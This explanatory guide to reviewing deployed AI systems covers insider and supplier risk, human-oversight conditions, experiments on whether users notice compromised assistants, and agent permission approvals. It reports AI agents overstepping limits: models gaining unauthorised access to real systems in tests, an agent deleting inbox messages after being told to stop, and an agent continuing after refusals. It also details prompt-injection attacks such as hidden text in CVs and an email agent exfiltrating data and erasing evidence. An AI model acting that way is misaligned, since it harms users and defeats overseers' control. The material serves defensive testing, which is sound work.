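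The retailer's tester should ask each supplier how many of its employees can export a full set of customer records and whether a large export alerts anyone. The contract should state how many hours the supplier has to hand over a list of the people affected.

Suppliers' staff can reach a deployer through code as well as data. In 2026 an attack on TanStack, a collection of open-source components for building websites, affected the keys with which OpenAI signs its apps. Computers use these signatures to check that a program comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports no malicious software signed with the keys and no effect on customers' passwords. The company still had to re-sign its apps for four operating systems and ask Mac users to update by 12 June. The review should therefore cover anyone who can publish a new version of a component that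 the deployer installs, including volunteers the deployer doesn't know.

### Contractors and insiders

Some people misuse access they were legitimately given. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 40 companies early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly got into it on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from details that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

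SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment, and said it had seen no sign of activity beyond that supplier.

The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published the story. The contractor's credentials were genuine, so a login check would have accepted them. Unusual use would have been a better warning, such as activity on the account when its owner had no evaluation work to do. Contractors' accounts should also expire when the task ends, so that someone has to decide to keep one open.

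A contractor can also create an opening by mistake. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on that environment's configuration, with no second barrier. It also attributes the incidents partly to the models' own behaviour, so there was more than one possible remedy. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation.

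In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said there was no indication of customer data theft (Pandey, 2026, *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*). No court has yet ruled on the charge.

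For anyone reviewing an AI system, the engineer's alleged use of an AI tool for OpenAI's staff matters more than the recorder. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites a court filing that says he used the tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The article adds that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him. If the filing is right, the tool worked as intended, because it answered an employee who was allowed to ask.

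Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices also told reporters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The size of the shared code store may once have deterred people from snooping, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain its model weights.

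The review should therefore cover what people can find out as well as what they can change. At the retailer, the tester could log in as an ordinary service worker and ask the staff assistant for the supervisors' home addresses, or for the times when only one supervisor is on duty.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Oversight staff need a closer look because an attacker may gain simply by keeping them from acting. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and conclude that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. An attacker can remove each of these conditions at the retailer while every technical control keeps working.

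The person must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access, and it doesn't require perfect knowledge. Suppose a caller posing as the model supplier tells a supervisor that this week's warnings about duplicate refunds are a known fault. The warnings still appear on her screen, but she ignores them.

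She also needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has none if her stop button is broken or if the company routinely disregards what she does. An attacker could take this power away by reporting her account as stolen. The help desk would then lock it, as the security policy requires, and she couldn't block a payment until morning.

Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who threatens her family can make her approve a claim with her own password and security key, and the system will record a valid login. Boredom and exhaustion also weaken self-control, even without an attacker. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. An attacker who knows the shift pattern can wait until the person on duty is likely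 to be bored or tired.

Lastly, the supervisor must want to reduce the risk, which Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A bribed supervisor may know the system thoroughly and have full power over it, but her skill helps the fraudster because she knows which claims the finance department never checks.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So a deployer that gave a supervisor no way to tell that a claim was false can't fairly put all the blame on her for approving it. The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how people felt, not how many errors they caught, but it suggests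 that making approval a formality could reduce a person's understanding of the job as well as their power.

Ditz and colleagues treat the four conditions as assets to protect in their threat model. They count a stolen password as an attack on self-control because the system attributes the thief's actions to the member of staff. This use of the term is too broad, because someone whose password is stolen still controls what she does, whereas someone acting under threat doesn't. The two cases also need different remedies, since a security key helps against password theft but not against threats.

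A person who meets all four conditions may still miss an error. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed, with some operators catching automated mistakes and others accepting them. The conditions are most useful for identifying what is missing.

### Hardening the roles

Ditz and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise phishing and impersonation, with simulated attacks and role play, as well as clear rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for reporting threats. They call their list a minimal set and leave the evaluation of how well common measures work for oversight to future research. The case for the measures below therefore rests on reasoning and incidents, not on comparisons between deployers that did and didn't adopt them.

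**Separation of duties** means that no single person can both make a harmful change and hide it. Ditz and colleagues propose layers of oversight for their eye clinic, where a doctor might otherwise have to report her own mistake. The retailer could let one administrator edit prompts and the other manage accounts and logs, with a manager covering holidays. The two administrators could still collude or share passwords. Limiting how many people have sensitive access also leaves fewer people for an attacker to bribe. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to model weights or customer data.

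**A second approval for prompt changes** is the obvious response to the Grok incident, but software has to enforce it by blocking publication until a second account approves. The approver should see the old and new wording side by side, but may still approve a change without checking it properly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, at a time when problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Those reviewers were checking training material, not prompts, but a retailer's approver with forty changes waiting would be in much the same position.

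**Records that staff cannot alter** matter because a bribed or threatened person who can edit the log can hide what they did, as Ditz and colleagues point out. The retailer could send a copy of each entry to storage that the finance department controls and the administrators can't edit. This makes accepting a bribe riskier, though it won't prevent bribery. The records also protect honest staff if each entry includes the device and location as well as the name. Otherwise, when a thief uses a supervisor's stolen password, the log shows only the supervisor's name.

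**Protected reporting of coercion** gives a threatened person an alternative to complying. Ditz and colleagues ask for secure whistleblowing channels and a set procedure for escalating threats. The contact should be outside the person's line of management, since the pressure may come from a manager. The deployer should also promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an approval they made under threat. Some burglar alarms accept a code that appears to switch them off while calling for help. A refund screen could have a similar option that shows the usual confirmation but holds the payment and alerts security.

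**Workable shifts** protect attention and motivation. Ditz and colleagues warn that poor working conditions can erode both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that motivating work could make good intentions more likely. That effect is hoped for and has not been measured. Workload is easier to check. A supervisor who receives 120 claims in a six-hour shift has three minutes for each, without a break. If a careful check takes eight minutes, the retailer needs more supervisors or fewer claims that require approval, because further training won't close that gap.

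### When controls slow an urgent intervention

All this takes time. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" under such intense competition, AsiaOne reports. Anthropic, for example, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work this year, and its product teams paused most new features. But this objection is about speed, and a company can choose to release products more slowly.

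Delay is harder to accept in an emergency. If the refund assistant starts paying false claims at three in the morning, a supervisor who has to wake a colleague before she can stop it has lost some of the power her job requires. A two-person rule for every action would help the attacker by delaying her response.

One person can be allowed to stop the refund tool or restore the last approved prompt, even if restarting the tool or publishing new wording takes two. The Decoder notes that xAI dealt with the altered prompt by restoring the previous version, a step that needs no debate about wording. Either emergency action should alert other staff at once, and someone should review it the next day. The person acting alone should be able to restore only the latest approved version, because an older one might contain a mistake that the retailer has since fixed.

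Letting one person stop the system also creates an opening for attack, since a convincing caller could talk a supervisor into doing it. For the retailer, this would mean a night of late refunds, which would cost less than a night of false ones. A shutdown may be much more dangerous for other deployers. Ditz and colleagues note that the clinic's retinal scanner could still perform emergency examinations if the rest of the network failed, but that the doctors could not oversee them effectively. Such a deployer has to decide in advance what its staff will do without the system, and who may decide alone to shut it down.

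The tester can measure how long staff on the quietest shift take to stop the system, from the first alarm to the last blocked payment. If they spend most of that time looking for the second approver's telephone number, the rule should not require a second approval at that point.

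## How to test whether users notice a compromised assistant

A supervisor who can stop the refund assistant within a minute still has to notice that something is wrong. She may not, because people tend to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. The first is a commission error, in which a person follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, the supervisor might approve a claim that the customer's photo contradicts. The second is an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. She might overlook a run of £95 refunds because the assistant never flagged them.

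A tester can measure whether users notice a compromised assistant by secretly compromising one and giving people ordinary work to do with it. Researchers have run several such experiments, and deployers can learn nearly as much from the weaknesses in the designs as from the results.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment with 303 paid online participants on HAT-Lab, a platform the researchers had built for the purpose. Each person spent about 40 minutes doing three of nine tasks with an AI agent's help. Each task came with a role, a goal and realistic materials, such as a stack of CVs or a working mailbox. Participants did not know that the researchers had compromised the agent in every task.

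| Agent's job | What went wrong | How a user could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert put an odd spelling in the letter | Read the letter |
| Rank job candidates | Hidden text in a CV exaggerated one person's qualifications | Compare the ranking with the CVs |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a questionnaire raised a patient's depression score | Add up the answers |
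| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code skewed the assessment | Read the code |
| Search the web | A web page made the agent switch off its search tool and invent citations | Open the citations |
| Suggest a software package | A planted guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package | Look up the package |
| Book appointments and travel | The agent copied health details into a flight booking | Read the booking form |
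| Answer email | A message made the agent send out personal data and delete the evidence | Check a separate log, if there is one |
| Compare taxi fares | A tool's description made the agent add $10 to a rival's price | Look up the rival's price |

Li and colleagues classify the first five attacks as prompt injection. The email and the taxi tool's description also contained instructions that the agent followed, so seven of the nine attacks are prompt injection in the broad sense. A better model or narrower access could have stopped most of these attacks before they reached the user, so the experiment tests how well people work as the last check. A low score is as much a reason to strengthen the earlier checks as to train the staff.

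Participants saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a static notice at the start. The second was a small icon and reminder beside each of the agent's replies. The third interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The questionnaire for each task asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as sensing a risk. Participants counted as identifying the attack only if they also correctly described how it worked.

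With the static notice, participants sensed something wrong 8.6% of the time and identified the attack 2.7% of the time. The reminder raised the rate at which they sensed something wrong to 20.0%. With the alert, they sensed something wrong 25.0% of the time and identified the attack 17.2% of the time. Even with an alert meant to stop them, people usually finished the task and reported nothing odd.

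### People or trials?

The paper's summary says that 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but that figure appears to be the share of trials, where a trial is one person doing one task. The static-notice group had 183 people. Fifteen of them would be 8.2% and sixteen would be 8.7%, whereas 47 of the group's 549 trials is 8.6%. The other two rates match 36 and 45 of 180 trials. Another table shows that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed at least one attack.

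The more useful figure depends on the attack. The rate per trial is the better guide if a fraudster needs only one false claim to succeed. When the same attack reaches many employees, one report can warn everyone. If ten employees each had an independent 8.6% chance of noticing, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did, but this would help only if that person told someone.

The group sizes don't agree either. In the method section, Li and colleagues report that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their result tables list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but only the second reproduces the published rates. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps they recruited some groups later or moved people between them, in which case the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between 8.6% and 25.0% is wide enough that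 the alert probably did help, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

### No honest agent for comparison

All nine tasks contained an attack, so nobody knows how often these participants would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. AI agents often produce odd output even when no one is attacking them. If people had answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8% of clean tasks, a rate of 8.6% in attacked tasks would mean they had barely noticed the attacks.

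The same gap makes it hard to tell whether the alert helped people see the problem or made them suspicious of everything. Such suspicion is less likely to have affected the identification rate, since participants had to explain what had happened, though the alert may have given some of them a hint. There was also no group without a warning.

After asking what the participant had noticed, the questionnaire described the manipulation and asked how serious it was. Anyone who completed it between tasks would have started the next task on guard. That would raise the detection rates, so staff with no such hint might notice less often.

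Participants rated the severity of the medical problem after reading about the attack, so the rating can't show what they knew while they were working. This undermines Li and colleagues' conclusion that people recognise a risky task but don't act more safily. That conclusion is based on participants rating the problem 4.33 out of 5 for severity yet noticing only 7.3% of the attacks in that task.

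### Experts and confidence

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding experience noticed less than everyone else. With the static notice, they noticed in 14 of 207 trials (6.8%), compared with 33 of 342 (9.6%) for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They also did worse on the two coding tasks, but only about 60 people in the static-notice group did each task. The overall comparison also counted programmers as experts on tasks outside their field, such as reading a medical report.

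*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues that is a better test of expertise because the participants, who were radiologists, did their own kind of work. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still reduced the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

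In HAT-Lab, participants' confidence did not predict whether they noticed attacks. About three quarters of them felt sure that they could spot problems with AI. In the analysis of individual traits, the more confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and the less confident 8.9%, which is no real difference. A deployer therefore learns little by asking staff whether they would spot a compromised assistant.

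People who reported low trust in the agent's work noticed far more often, 23.2% against 7.0%. The researchers asked about trust after the task, though, so some of these people may have lost trust because they had noticed something. The difference therefore doesn't show that sceptical staff are safer.

### Suspicion without action, and action without suspicion

A smaller experiment from October 2025 did include an honest assistant. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people they were trying out a new security chatbot. Each person set up a Windows work computer in five tasks, such as choosing a password and configuring the firewall. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning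 off the screen lock.

Participants followed the bad advice in more than half of the 30 tasks, but the paper gives inconsistent counts. It reports 16 tasks in one place, and elsewhere reports that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some, which would make 20.

Participants did sense a difference between the two chatbots, distrusting the honest one in 8 of 42 ratings and the compromised one in 17 of 28. Some of the eight distrustful ratings may have been justified, because the honest chatbot made mistakes, such as recommending a 30-minute delay before the screen locked. The bad advice also always came last, so tiredness or practice could have affected the ratings.

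Distrust can have little effect on what people do, which HAT-Lab could not show. A participant who wrote "I dislike AI and I don't trust it" still opened two firewall ports on the chatbot's advice. Another had no experience with firewalls and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". They had no internet access, so rejecting the advice would have left them with no other guidance.

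People were better at rejecting advice when they could picture the danger. Most distrusted the suggestion to turn off the screen lock. But running several antivirus programs at once sounded like extra protection, and the people fooled by that suggestion were mostly those who didn't know the programs can interfere with one another. When the chatbot correctly described where to find a Windows setting, some participants were more inclined to trust its bad advice on what to do there.

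Supervising an agent can also help people avoid manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share their data. They did eight tasks themselves and supervised a recording of an AI agent doing eight others. Supervision raised the share of people who avoided the manipulation in ten of the 16 tasks, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in two. (The figure of 14 improvements in the paper's text doesn't match its table.) For the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

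Yet people noticed manipulation less often when they supervised the agent, reporting none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without recognising the trick. A test would need to record people's actions and ask about their suspicions to detect both this protection and the doubts of people in the chatbot study.

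### Whether people learn from a bad assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people lose trust in an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time.

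Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. The questions were deliberately hard (students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing), so people who know their subject might do better. Still, a retailer that never tells its supervisors which approved claims turned out to be false is asking them to judge the assistant without the evidence that mattered most in this study. Sending them the finance department's findings each month would take little work.

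Two studies of programmers show why a test needs a comparison with work done without the assistant. In *Exploring the impact of intervention methods on developers security behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested MD5, which is no longer safe for passwords, and trust in the assistant's code was high. The assistant may not be responsible for all the insecure code in such a study. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked both with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and nobody produced a fully secure solution either way, although the researchers had told them in advance that security would count.

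There is less evidence from real workplaces, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments in that trial. But the researchers had not compromised the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that the physicians would have caught bad advice.

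### When warnings help

In HAT-Lab, the interrupting alert helped most where the user could check the output quickly:

| Task | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Taxi fares | 7.9% | 15% |

A user with doubts can reread a cover letter or try to open a citation. But a user would have needed the rival company's real price to detect the false taxi fare. The mail agent had deleted the evidence, so even a careful search by a suspicious user might have found nothing. These figures are rough, since only about 20 people did each task with the alert, but the explanation fits other research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. It adds that the AI's explanations don't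 reliably reduce over-trust and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Warnings can also reassure users. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or alert often said they trusted AI more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security. A vague warning that appears all day could have the same effect on the retailer's supervisors.

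More specific warnings worked better in an October 2026 experiment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. About half saw labels on manipulative replies and could open an explanation that highlighted the exact words. On a 100-point scale, people with the labels moved 3.3 points towards the belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them. Those who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot much less. Their opinion of its ethics fell more than their intention to act on its advice.

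This was close to a best case for a warning, because the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real attacker won't supply that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier hardly agreed with the human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much good advice people would reject after a false warning.

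False warnings would be common in practice because attacks are rare. Suppose one refund claim in 1,000 has a corrupted summary, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 claims, the supervisors would see nine correct alerts and about 200 false ones. Most supervisors would soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

The detector has to be much more accurate, or each alert has to be very quick to check. A supervisor might resolve an alert in ten seconds if it shows the customer's photo beside the assistant's description of it. If the alert only reads "this summary may be unreliable", she has to do the whole investigation herself.

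### How far paid participants stand for staff

HAT-Lab paid its participants €9 an hour. They had an incentive to finish and lost nothing if the wrong candidate got the job. They also had no experience of the agent's normal output. A supervisor who has handled televisions for six years may recognize a strange claim at once, and she may have to explain a large loss to her manager. Both should help her notice a compromised assistant.

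Two other differences make her less likely to notice an attack. She may be on her eightieth claim of the day, while the participants did only three fresh tasks. She may also go months without meeting an attack, but every task in the study contained one. All the participants rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic, but a realistic task doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to worry about the outcome. It isn't clear which differences matter more, so a deployer calculating its own risk needs a figure from its own staff rather than the 8.6%.

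### Running a noticing test

The retailer can build a test around the supervisors' ordinary work. The tester makes a copy of the approval screen that can't pay out real money and fills it with 60 invented claims based on old ones. Forty-eight are routine. Each of the other 12 has two versions with the same summary, which describes the photo as showing a cracked television. The photo shows a cracked television in the honest version and an intact one in the compromised version.

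Each of the four supervisors sees six of the 12 claims in the honest version and the other six in the compromised version, with the two sets swapped for half of the supervisors. Every claim appears equally often in both versions, so an unusually easy photo can't distort the comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also compares erroneous with error-free AI advice. Mixing the versions throughout the session avoids the problem in the chatbot study, where the bad advice always came last.

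Before the test, a colleague who knows about the false summaries should try to prove each one wrong, using only the information and time the supervisors will have. If she can't, the retailer should put the missing evidence on the screen before testing the supervisors.

The supervisors shouldn't know that the session is about noticing attacks. Lit and colleagues told participants they were evaluating a chatbot's usefulness, and asked about its clarity and helpfulness as well as its trustworthiness. The retailer could ask its supervisors to try a new layout for the approval screen, and use their comments. Well in advance, it should tell all staff that it sometimes runs tests with false material, without giving dates. It should also agree the plan with whoever represents them.

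During the session, the software records whether each supervisor opens the photo, whether she approves or holds the claim, and whether she reports a problem. The tester waits until after the last claim to ask whether anything seemed unusual. The results should list "yes" and "unsure" answers separately, and should also keep trust separate from action. Lit and colleagues used participants' actions to help decide whether a middling trust score meant trust or distrust, which blurs the difference between trust and action.

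The retailer's results might look like this:

| | Compromised version | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 24 | 24 |
| Opened the photo | 10 | 9 |
| Held the claim | 8 | 3 |
| Reported a problem | 1 | 0 |

The supervisors held a third of the false claims and an eighth of the genuine ones. The difference, about 21 percentage points, is a fairer measure of noticing than the 33% alone. The supervisors didn't open the photo in 14 of the 24 compromised cases, so the first improvement to try is a screen that shows it automatically. Only one of the eight holds led to a report. In a real attack, the other seven would have saved the retailer some money without warning anyone that the assistant was compromised.

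The tester should also report results for each person. If one supervisor made six of the eight holds, the retailer is well protected only when she is on duty. Twenty-four decisions by four people are too few for a precise estimate, and planning a larger exercise includes working out how many would be enough. The result applies only to checking summaries, since people may treat an agent's permission requests differently.

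To test a warning, a deployer needs a comparison group that doesn't see it. The warning should also appear on some honest claims, about as often as the real detector would flag them by mistake. Otherwise, the test will reward supervisors for believing every alert.

The tester should debrief each supervisor on the same day, showing her which claims were false and where the clue was, and asking what she was thinking when she decided. Lit and colleagues also explained the correct security advice and let participants withdraw their data without losing their pay. The report to managers should leave out names, as the map does. The retailer should also make clear which output was genuine. In the DISARM experiment, people's trust in AI assistants generally fell after they used the manipulative chatbot and learned the truth, whether or not they had seen the labels.

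Supervisors who have been debriefed will probably tell their colleagues about the test, so everyone should take it within a day or two. The test may also teach them something. In HAT-Lab, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody checked whether they were. The retailer could check its own supervisors by repeating the test a few months later with a different kind of false summary.

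## How to check what users approve and share

The noticing test measures how people treat an assistant's advice. Agents also pause many times a day to request approval, and each approval can release data or change a system. Testers therefore need to know what people approve in practice as well as what the settings permit.

### What a permission request contains

Suppose one of the retailer's administrators asks a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, to tidy up the refund assistant's software. Before the agent changes a file, the program that controls its tools pauses and shows the proposed command with a few buttons. "Yes" approves only this action, while "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a standing approval, which may last for the session or much longer. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel was also a standing approval.

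A standing approval can be much broader than the request that prompted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces a prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. One option was to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files. As worded, this would also cover edits to other files.

Refusing an agent's request can block less than the user expects. One developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach complied with the refusals.

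In some systems, a file's location determines whether an agent needs the user's approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents may read logs and edit the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's permissions. On any system, the tester should check whether the agent can edit any file that sets its permissions.

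Setting labels can also be wrong. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its access to a folder when they reopened an old session, and they found no way to revoke that access within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without the permission that the ordinary chat required. These products change quickly, so a tester should repeat the checks on the current version.

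Typing "ask me first" into the chat gives even less protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Like the retailer's £100 refund limit, such a rule is reliable only if software outside the model enforces it.

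### Consent to a description

A click shows that the user agreed to the text on the screen, which may include little information about what happens next. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little (a few reports involved both). People chose which incidents to publish, so the counts don't show how often approvals go wrong.

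An action can also match its description and still go beyond what the user wanted. A developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Approval steps generally fail when a harmful action has an ordinary description or follows a long run of harmless requests.

Showing people the effect of a command would help. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files it altered. That works for edits and deletions, but it can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so users still need to approve access to secrets beforehand.

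### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. About three quarters looked more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

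Such answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, with separate questions about reviewing code and approving actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who checks every line of a finished program can still miss that the agent read a password file while writing it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

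"At least one of seven" is an easy threshold to meet, and approving a familiar, harmless command without checking it is often sensible. The rates for single types of action were lower, ranging from 36% for using the internet or outside services to 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, which is the hardest to justify.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps some had learned of the risks through their own mistakes. Whatever the reason, a deployer shouldn't expect staff to review actions more closely just because their training included alarming stories.

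Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. Seeing the concrete changes may help, but careful developers may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions.

### What the usage data show

Company records of what users approve don't depend on users' memories. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

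The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97 requests in 100 if only the other three were bad. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean that someone spotted a danger either, since people also reject plans they find clumsy.

The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and partway through each session one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most prompts, which gives it a reason to stress human failings. But even if real users refused three times as often,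 they would still approve most dangerous commands.

Many requests never reach a person. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people saw.

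### Repeated warnings before AI agents

Browser designers faced this problem years earlier. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of about 25 million browser warnings. People continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's, so people ignore some warnings more often than others.

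Later studies with brain scans and eye tracking found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. With agents, the usual term is approval fatigue, which also covers the effort of answering. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action took about eight seconds over each, so 300 requests would take 40 minutes. A developer with a deadline will probably not spend that long, even if every prompt is clear.

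### More automatic approval and more interruptions

As users gain experience with a coding agent, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on how people use its coding agent. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

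This could be a better way to supervise. An experienced user may watch where the work is heading and step in when something looks wrong, rather than judge each command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives roughly this interpretation of the figures. Someone who has learned what normal work looks like should also be quicker to notice anything unusual.

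The same figures could also reflect growing carelessness, because people who no longer check actions beforehand have more mistakes left to catch later and so interrupt more often. They may also give the agent harder tasks. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the report, includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be users adjusting the product to their taste.

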